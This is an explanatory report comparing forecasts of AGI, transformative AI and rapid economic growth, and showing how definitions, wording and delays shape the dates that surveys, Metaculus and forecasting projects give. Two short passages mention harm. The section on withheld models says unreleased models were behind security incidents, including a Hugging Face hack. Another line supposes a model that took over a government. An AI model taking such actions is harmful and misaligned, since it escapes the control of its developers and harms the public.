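The word "takeoff", which forecasters use for the very rapid change that advanced AI might bring, is ambiguous in the same way. Nick Bostrom measures a takeoff by AI's abilities and calls it slow if AI needs decades or centuries to get from human level to superintelligence. Paul Christiano measures it by the economy and calls it slow if output doubles within four years before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would pass a 15% growth threshold. If AI improved enormously inside a laboratory before anyone else used it,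 the takeoff could be fast by Bostrom's measure while the economy hardly changed.

### Forecasts of the first capable system

Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI by how much it could speed up economic growth, but her 2020 model, biological anchors, forecasts a much earlier moment. It estimates how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, using comparisons such as the computing power of the human brain, and then projects when somebody could afford that much. Her median for that date is about 2050. A company would still have to pay for the training, make it work and find customers before growth could speed up.

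A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, who found that Cotra had forecast spending and the price of computation well but had badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, but the actual rate was about 200%. If training becomes affordable once algorithms need only a thousandth of the computation they need today, reaching that point takes 26 years at the slower rate and just over six at the faster one. Sarma and colleagues mention updated versions of models like Cotra's with central estimates around 2030.

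The AI Futures Project dates abilities instead. It defines two of its main milestones by what a leading AI company would prefer:

| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | The company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | The company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI |
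| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and can automate all white-collar work |

The company doesn't have to lay anyone off or sell the AI, so it could reach all three milestones without outsiders noticing.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the project's latest forecasts, dated November 10. Lifland and colleagues all think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given even odds of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that progress was 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI's help. Even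 under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4%.

Several simpler methods agree fairly well with the new dates. They extend recent trends in AI's research judgment, in how much it helps researchers, and in the share of Anthropic's work it automates, and they place the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. But these methods aren't independent, because most rely on data from Anthropic, including what its employees say about their own productivity.

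The AI Futures Project explained in August that its forecasts are conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible, without a government or company slowing it down. If a reader accepts a 50% chance of TED-AI before 2028 on that condition, but sees a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, her overall forecast is 0.6 × 50%, or 30%.

Even a date in a title can mislead. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which AI surpasses people in 2027, the year its authors considered most likely. Their medians were later, because they thought AI might well take much longer but could hardly arrive much sooner. They also predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact than the industrial revolution, but over the next decade rather than in 2027.

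Forecast dates can differ even when the definition is the same. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) uses a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's. METR objected that a single parameter in the larger model could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether the length of the tasks AI can do grows faster than exponentially. The milestone is the same, so the 21-year difference comes entirely from uncertainty about AI progress. The AI Futures Project has since added two other ways to date the milestone, from programmers' productivity and from AI companies' revenue, and in August all three gave similar dates.

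### How long the effects take to follow

American factories started using electricity in the late nineteenth century. Sarma and colleagues cite research, including the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which found that productivity gains across manufacturing came two to four decades after first adoption. At first, many owners replaced a steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up cheaper single-story buildings. Owners whose steam engines still ran well had little reason to rebuild sooner.

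AI can reach people much faster, through the computers, phones and networks they already have. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. According to Stanford's AI Index, cited in Shimabukuro (2026), generative AI reached 53% of adults in the surveyed countries within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet.

Counting users doesn't show how much their work has changed, though. In the same index, 88% of organizations use AI in at least one part of their business, but a company would count even if a single department used a chatbot to draft letters and all its other work stayed the same.

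Early studies of AI at work found small or negative effects. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools than without them, although they believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A study of Denmark's labor market found minimal economic effects up to early 2024. Both studies concern AI far weaker than today's. The AI Futures Project cites a later METR study in which AI made programmers between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast. It also cites an April 2026 survey by Anthropic in which employees estimated an average speed-up of four times. The survey is weak evidence of the exact size of the speed-up, because the programmers in the 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

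Low productivity figures might also mean only that companies are still reorganizing. Economists describe a "productivity J-curve", in which a company first pays for training and new ways of working and sees the gains years later. Slow growth today therefore can't show whether a technology will matter enormously in 2040 or never matter much.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI's capabilities will. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, that electricity and the internet are "normal" technologies too. They argue that AI's effects will come long after its capabilities, not that the effects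 will be small.

Kapoor and colleagues also think people can shorten the delay. When someone claims that AI will soon cure most diseases, skeptics often reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree, but ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing and whether regulators could work differently. If so, the length of the delay depends partly on political decisions, and a forecaster can't estimate it from technology alone.

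The main objection to assuming that AI will take as long as electricity did is that very capable AI might speed up its own adoption. An electric motor couldn't plan a better factory, but AI could redesign a company's work, rewrite its software and train its staff. Companies afraid of losing to competitors would have a strong reason to let it. This is a good argument, but it is much weaker where the delay comes from waiting for permission or construction, because AI that writes a perfect building permit application still can't approve it. The delay will probably be months for some software and decades for some physical industries.

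### How a delay changes probabilities

A delay between capability and effects moves the date of the effects later, but it also makes them less likely by any given year. Suppose a forecaster believes that:

- Capable AI will arrive in 2030, 2035 or 2045, with equal chances.
- Large effects would follow either 5 or 20 years later, with equal chances.
- There is a 60% chance that large effects will follow at all.

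She thinks capable AI is 67% likely by 2040, because two of her three dates fall before then. The dates and delays make six equally likely combinations, and the effects could arrive by 2040 in only two of them: 2030 plus 5 years, and 2035 plus 5 years. The chance of large effects by 2040 is therefore 2/6 × 60%, or 20%.

| By the end of | Capable AI exists | Large effects, if they are certain to follow | Large effects, with a 60% chance of following |
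|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 2035 | 67% | 17% | 10% |
| 2040 | 67% | 33% | 20% |
| 2050 | 100% | 67% | 40% |
| 2055 | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| 2065 | 100% | 100% | 60% |

Her median year is 2035 for capable AI and 2055 for large effects. That 20-year gap is longer than her average delay of 12.5 years, partly because she sees a 40% chance that the effects never follow. If she put that chance above 50%, she would have no median year for the effects, however soon she expected the AI.

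The example assumes that the delay doesn't depend on when the AI arrives, which may be wrong. Companies and governments might be unprepared for AI that arrived in 2030, but by 2045 they would have had time to get ready. If the delay were always 20 years after a 2030 arrival and 5 years after a 2045 one, the chance of effects by 2040 would fall to 10%. If AI arrived early because progress was explosive, the short delay might follow the 2030 arrival instead, and the chance would rise to 30%.

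Now suppose the forecaster reads the AI Futures Project's update and becomes certain that capable AI will arrive in 2028. If her views on what happens afterward don't change, the effects arrive in 2033, in 2048 or never, and the chance of them by 2040 is 50% × 60%, or 30%. Becoming certain about when the AI will arrive has raised her forecast of its effects by only ten percentage points. As AI gets closer, a forecast of transformation depends less on when AI will arrive and more on how people will respond to it.

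### What Metaculus forecasters expect

Metaculus has asked about both the delay and the chance that rapid growth follows at all. In July 2026, 69 forecasters answering its question *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed* expected 3.35 years between AGI and the first time world output stands 25% above its previous peak. At the end of 2024, 166 forecasters put the chance of a year of 30% growth within 15 years of human-level AI at 59%, almost the same as the 60% in the example. The middle half of their answers, however, ran from 25% to 75%.

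With these two numbers and the example's dates for capable AI, the chance of large effects by 2040 is about 39%, almost twice the earlier result. The increase comes from replacing an even chance of a 20-year delay with a delay of just over three years.

Other Metaculus estimates suggest a much longer wait. In July 2025, the median for growth of 30% was more than 13 years later than the median for Aldred and Barnett's question about transformative AI, while the estimated interval between AGI and 25% growth was only 4.16 years. The questions use different growth thresholds and different kinds of AI, so the numbers needn't match. But some of the discrepancy probably comes from futures in which growth never speeds up. Those futures push the median year for growth later, but they don't affect the interval, which can only be measured if growth reaches 25%. Quoting the interval alone therefore makes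 rapid growth look much more certain than forecasters think it is.

Rapid growth might even come before AGI. In October 2025, the middle half of Metaculus' forecast for the interval between the two began about a year and a half before AGI (*What will be the real world GDP*, 2020). AI that fell short of AGI could cause rapid growth by itself, for instance through a few important discoveries.

The forecasts of growth after AGI are lower than the short interval would suggest. In June 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *Five years after AGI* (2024) was growth of 9.4% a year, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 3.9% to 23.3%. This is hard to reconcile with even odds of 25% growth within about four years of AGI, unless growth surges and then falls back. Only 32 people had answered the question, so the simplest explanation is that different people answered each question.

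### Capable AI that nobody can buy

RAND's three moments suggest that people use an AI widely before it transforms society. But an AI could transform society through a discovery without being widely used, because people don't need the AI to use what it discovered.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills 2026), published by Axios on November 24, reported that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed that anyone could release these models safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Most of this comes from more than two dozen anonymous sources. Neither company denied the debate in the replies Mills quotes. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it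 might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

Unreleased models have already had effects outside the companies that developed them. An Anthropic mathematician used one to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had tried to prove for more than 150 years. Anthropic has also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and unreleased models were behind several security incidents, including a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

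Whether a withheld model counts as AGI depends on small differences in wording. LEAP's definition requires a commercially available system. One of the Metaculus questions in the Longterm Wiki's saved listing asks when the first weakly general AI will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". For models that have all the abilities that each definition requires, the results are:

| Definition | Secret model | Announced model that outsiders can't use | Model on sale |
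|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's Superhuman AI Researcher | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Metaculus' weakly general AI | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts |
| LEAP's AGI | Doesn't count | Doesn't count | Counts |

A model that a company never sold would not be AGI by LEAP's definition, even if it cured cancer or took over a government. It could still be transformative by Karnofsky's, which has no condition about sales.

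Requiring a sale can also reverse the order of two forecasts. Suppose one forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that some company will have a capable enough system by 2030, but only a 50% chance that the company would then sell it. Her forecast for AGI on sale is 40%. Another forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance of such a system and a 90% chance that the company would then sell it, so his forecast is 54%. She expects faster progress than he does, but anyone who saw only the final numbers would think the opposite.

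A company could also withhold a model but sell products that use it. Some people Mills interviewed would like companies to do this with the most advanced AI, so that outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. A product that let mathematicians submit problems to a withheld model would be on sale, but it probably wouldn't meet LEAP's definition, which covers every mainly non-physical occupation.

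A definition without a commercial condition avoids these problems, but it makes forecasts harder to check because outsiders may not learn of a capability until long after it exists. METR could estimate how much Anthropic's progress had sped up only because Anthropic let METR's staff see internal data. Sarma and colleagues want AI companies to adopt a standard measure of how much of their research AI has automated, so they can share the results if necessary.

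Sarma and colleagues also recommend basing different policies on different evidence. Governments can often wait for changes in the economy before they adjust education or support for workers, but safety measures should respond to what AI can do, because a dangerous ability can do harm before many people have access to it. A safety law that took effect only when a model went on sale would never apply to a model its developer kept internal, even if it brought humanity to the point of no return.

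## The same forecasters under different definitions

Forecasts that use different definitions usually come from different people too, so a gap between them could be due to the definitions or the people. A few surveys help separate these causes because the researchers asked the same people about several definitions or gave different definitions to similar groups.

### One tournament, four versions of advanced AI

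In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting threats to humanity. They discussed the questions in teams, and the institute rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive explanations. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the participants' forecasts about AI.

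In the tournament, the forecasters predicted when a single "advanced AI" system would pass four tests. The system would have to withstand two hours of questioning by people trying to tell it from a human, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems from job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. They also forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI existed.

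Most of them then answered a closing survey between November 2022 and February 2023. It defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor or AI that powers an equally profound transformation, which is almost exactly the Future Fund's definition. It defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world output in one year is more than 15% above its previous yearly peak.

The median answers were:

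| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| One system passes the four tests | 50% by 2060 | 50% by 2046 |
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 | 45.5% by 2050, 85% by 2100 |
| AGI, as the closing survey defined it | 13% by 2070 | 25% by 2070 |
| Transformative AI, as the closing survey defined it | 3.8% by 2070 | 16% by 2070 |

The superforecasters gave AI an even chance of passing the four tests by 2060. They put the chance of AGI at only 13% even by 2070, and the chance of transformative AI at less than a third of that.

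Some of the difference between the tournament and the closing survey comes from factors other than the definitions. The survey offered no rewards and involved no teamwork, and 78 superforecasters answered it, compared with about 33 for the question about the four tests. ChatGPT also came out while the survey was open, but that probably didn't cause the low forecasts, since an impressive new chatbot would be more likely to raise them than to lower them.

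The comparison between AGI and transformative AI is cleaner because both come from the same survey. If AI caused growth of 15%, that would almost certainly count as a profound transformation, so nearly every future that meets the second definition also meets the first. On that assumption, dividing one probability by the other gives the chance that AGI by 2070 would also bring 15% growth by then. It is 3.8/13, or about 29%, for the superforecasters and 16/25, or 64%, for the experts. (These are only rough guides to what any individual believes, because they divide one group median by another.)

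The experts' forecast was about twice the superforecasters' for AGI but more than four times theirs for transformative AI. A definition based on growth adds a second disagreement, about what AGI would do to the economy. That was also the main source of disagreement about the distant future in Karger and colleagues' later study of economic forecasts. Switching from AGI to transformative AI divided the superforecasters' probability by 3.4 but the experts' by only 1.6, so there is no standard way to convert a forecast of AGI into a forecast of growth.

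### Testing forecasts for consistency

Some differences between forecasts come from differences in definition, while others are mistakes. If meeting one definition implies meeting another, the stricter definition can't have the higher probability or the earlier median year. A forecaster who breaks this rule has made an error regardless of what happens, though following it doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast.

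The closing survey contains such an error. It asked about growth of 15% twice, once as the definition of transformative AI by 2070 and once simply as a question about world output by 2100:

| Group | 15% growth by 2070, called "transformative AI" | 15% growth by 2100, with no mention of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.8% | 3% |
| All experts | 16% | 10% |
| AI specialists among the experts | 15% | 5% |

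Any year before 2070 is also before 2100, so every number in the last column should be at least as high as the one beside it. Where one is lower, taking medians can't be the cause, because if everyone in a group gives the later date at least as high a probability as the earlier one, the group's median for the later date must be at least as high too. Assuming the same people answered both questions, some of them contradicted themselves.

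Hadshar points out the superforecasters' contradiction, which is less than one percentage point and might come from careless rounding. The specialists' contradiction is much larger, because they gave the longer period a third of the probability they gave the shorter one.

The most likely cause is the phrase "transformative AI", which suggests a way for such growth to happen. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a similar effect among professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave the higher probability, even though two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.

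This makes it risky to interpret small differences between definitions. The AI specialists gave 20% to AGI by 2070 and 15% to transformative AI, and the stricter definition may explain that gap. But their forecast fell further, from 15% to 5%, when the question described the same growth without mentioning AI, even though it allowed 30 more years.

The closing survey also asked whether respondents agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years (by the end of 2072). About 38% of superforecasters agreed, but only 26% had given AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance. Among experts, 61% agreed, but 36% had given it at least a 50% chance. The two extra years can't explain such large gaps. Some respondents may have agreed with the statement while thinking of a looser definition of AGI than the one they had just used in their forecasts.

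### Every task and every job

The survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues shows a much larger gap. The researchers' combined answers give even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that can do every task, by 2047. They give even odds of full automation of labor (FAOL), meaning that every occupation could be fully automated, by 2116.

The survey's forecast for FAOL is 69 years later than its forecast for HLMI. But a job consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task (HLMI) should also be able to do every job (FAOL). FAOL should therefore arrive no later than HLMI, and perhaps a little earlier, since people also do tasks that aren't part of any job. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI Impacts Survey* that the contrast "makes no sense".

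AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) explains that different participants answered the two questions, so no single researcher necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts chose at random who got which question, so the two groups should have had similar beliefs about AI, and the difference in their answers must have come from the questions.

Sarma and colleagues describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay. But their description doesn't match the survey, which asked when occupations *could* be automated and told respondents to ignore adoption. Some respondents may have considered adoption anyway, because it is hard to imagine a world without human judges or priests and think only about whether a machine could do the work.

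Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap, but they mention two other differences between the questions. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain some of the gap but probably not most of it. A researcher who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 under that assumption would lower the estimate to 25% without it only if they saw a 50% chance of a disruption severe enough to prevent HLMI.

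The other difference, which may matter more, is that people who answered the FAOL question had first considered particular occupations, such as truck driver and surgeon. "Every task" is easy to read as a general level of machine intelligence, whereas someone who has been thinking about surgeons may look for the one job that a machine could never do. Suppose there are 1,000 occupations, and each has a 99.9% chance of being automatable by some year, independently of the others. The chance that all 1,000 are automatable by then is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The same logic applies to tasks, but a respondent is less likely to think of it without a list of examples.

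The 69-year gap between the medians also exaggerates how much the two groups disagreed. The chance of HLMI rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, an average of two percentage points a year. The chance of FAOL rises from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, an average of about half a point a year. At that slower rate, a forecast that was ten points higher in every year would have a median about 20 years earlier. The two forecasts reach 10% only ten years apart.

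The gap is nothing new:

| Year of survey | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About 2061 | About 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In one year, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the forecast for FAOL moved 48 years earlier. Someone who followed only the FAOL forecast would think researchers had changed their minds dramatically.

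The dates in this table also depend on how the analysts combined the answers. The 2016 figure for FAOL comes from fitting a curve to each person's answers and averaging the curves. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the median of the individual answers is 100 years, or 2116, which is 20 years earlier than the figure in the table. The dates depend on how the question was asked, too. In 2016, half of the respondents gave a year for each of several probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of several years. According to Sarma and colleagues, framing effects of this kind can move an estimate by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

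*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) recommends combining the answers about HLMI and FAOL and showing how widely individual responses vary. The forecast chance of HLMI is 50% by 2047. The forecast chance of FAOL is 10% by 2037 and 50% by 2116, so it must be between 10% and 50% by 2047. If both groups count equally, the combined chance by 2047 is between 30% and 50%, and the combined median is between 2047 and 2116.

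This seems better than keeping whichever date looks more sensible. Mowshowitz considers 2047 late but reasonable and rejects 2116. His preference for the earlier date is easy to understand given AI's progress since 2023. But the survey gives no reason to trust one group more than the other, although the people who gave the later date had thought about some specific jobs.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in late 2024 and, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, described the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The 2023 figures are therefore better evidence of how wording can change a forecast than of what AI researchers expect today.

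### From half of human tasks to 99%

An older survey changed the definition one step at a time. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. The paper defined transformative AI as AI that transforms society by replacing people in at least half of economically useful work. The questionnaire left out both that term and "AGI", and instead asked when AI would be able to do a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do, at least as well as a typical human.

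They also distinguished between many specialized systems that could do the tasks collectively and a single broad system that could do them by itself. The median number of years until each had a 50% chance of existing was:

| Share of paid human tasks | Many systems together | One broad system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 years (2028) | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 years (2043) | 32.5 years (about 2050) |
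| 99% | 50 years (2068) | 50 years (2068) |

The same respondents expected transformative AI in 2028 if it means AI that can do half of all tasks, and in 2068 if it means AI that can do nearly all of them. They expected going from 90% of tasks to 99% to take as long as reaching 90%. Requiring a single system to do all the tasks added seven and a half years to the 90% forecast but nothing to the 99% forecast, perhaps because respondents thought only a very general system could do almost everything.

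These answers pass the consistency test. AI that can do 99% of tasks can also do 90% of them, and its forecast date is never the earlier of the two. The number of respondents who thought a scenario would never happen also rises with the share of tasks, from 5 for 50% to 15 for 99%. The order of the questions, from 50% to 99%, probably helped. Anyone who had just written "25 years" for 90% of tasks could easily see that 99% shouldn't come sooner. Respondents to the later HLMI and FAOL questions each saw only one of the two, so they had no other answer to compare theirs with.

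The 2018 numbers are mainly of historical interest as forecasts. They are still useful for showing how much a forecast depends on whether the definition includes the last few percent of work, even among people who otherwise agree about AI.

### Experts who share a definition

If differences in definition explained all the disagreement between forecasts, people who used the same definition would agree. In the spring of 2026, LEAP's experts all used the panel's own definition of AGI in their forecasts, which includes a price limit of five times human cost and a comparison with 90th-percentile professionals.

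The median expert put the chance of this before 2100 at 80%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Assuming it happens by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

The dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, so a headline like "experts expect AGI by 2050" could easily mislead. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to 40% (0.8 × 50%). The chance is 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065. If it rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% around 2057 or 2058.

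The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 measures how uncertain a typical expert is, not how much experts disagree. Even with a detailed definition, that expert can't say whether AGI is 13 years away or nearly 40, and better wording wouldn't remove that uncertainty.

A shared definition is also hard to keep fixed. In a footnote, the institute says the same question is about AI that surpasses "the top human performance" on most non-physical work. That is a higher standard than the 90th percentile, so a reader who remembered only the footnote would think the 2050 forecast was for more capable AI than it is.

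Sarma and colleagues conclude that different definitions of AGI cause much of the apparent disagreement about it, but that substantial disagreement would remain if everyone used the same one. They note that people with similar training, in the same organization and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, for example, share models and definitions, yet their estimates of the probability that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

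Even the lower of those estimates is well above the 20% that LEAP's answers imply for AGI by 2039. LEAP's definition requires a sale and sets a price limit, while the AI Futures Project's requires more ability. The AI Futures Project's forecasts are also newer and assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Still, these differences seem unlikely to account for most of a gap of more than eleven years.

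Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of Anthropic staff but only 39% of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Both groups were considering the same event, so this looks like real disagreement about AI, although they may have had different discoveries in mind.

Another of their questions was about respondents' own jobs, so the same wording described different events for different people. Over half of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by 2030, compared with 5% of US workers. A programmer's work means writing software and a nurse's means lifting patients and giving injections, so the two could have identical beliefs about AI and still give opposite answers.

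People also had very different expectations about the discovery route and the replacement of ordinary workers. The share of Americans who expected a Nobel-level discovery was nearly eight times the share who expected AI to take over most of their own work. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more unemployment generally.

### How recent forecasts turned out

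Near-term forecasts show how well people predict AI progress when the outcome is clearly defined, such as the percentage of a fixed set of mathematics problems an AI has solved. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared such forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

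Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, included his own forecasts:

| Forecast | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems | 23% solved by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
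| Most forecasters' estimate of the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters' estimate of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers' median, in December 2024, for AI solving a famous open problem such as a Millennium problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

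Both of Todd's benchmark forecasts were higher than those of most other forecasters. He blames two mistakes for the errors in his forecasts. He wasn't sure that the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he predicted something between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that if AI's scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

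Vague definitions don't explain these misses, except perhaps the one that depends on what counts as a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems. Forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do over those 18 months, but they did better on its economic effects. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there haven't been any.

This matters when correcting today's forecasts for past errors. It is reasonable to suspect that LEAP's median of 2050 is too late, especially as the experts gave it before that autumn's mathematical discoveries. There is much less reason to move a forecast of 15% growth earlier by the same number of years. The absence of a boom in 2026 doesn't confirm low forecasts for the 2040s either, because hardly anyone expected one so soon.

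Todd's comparison has weaknesses. He chose which forecasts to include, and most of them concern benchmarks or AI companies' revenue, where progress has been especially fast. Eighteen months is also a short period for judging forecasts that cover decades. Still, the errors are large and mostly in the same direction.

### Definitions when the event is near

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2026 that definitions matter more as the event gets nearer. Suppose a forecaster expects a loose version of AGI some time in the next 60 years, with every year equally likely, and a stricter version six years after it. Choosing the stricter version lowers her probability of AGI by any deadline in that period by at most ten percentage points. If she later becomes sure that the loose version will arrive within 12 years, the same six-year difference can lower that probability by 50 points.

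Once people can try a system, they can disagree about whether it is AGI without predicting anything. Musser spoke to several researchers after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago, when AI models mastered language and could attempt an open-ended range of tasks. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness thinks a truly intelligent system would need far less data and computing power than today's models.

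Ben Goertzel, who helped establish AGI as a field of research, has used Astra. He says it works faster than he does, but it does nothing he couldn't do himself and lacks a creative spark. An employer who wanted cheap labor might care only about the speed.
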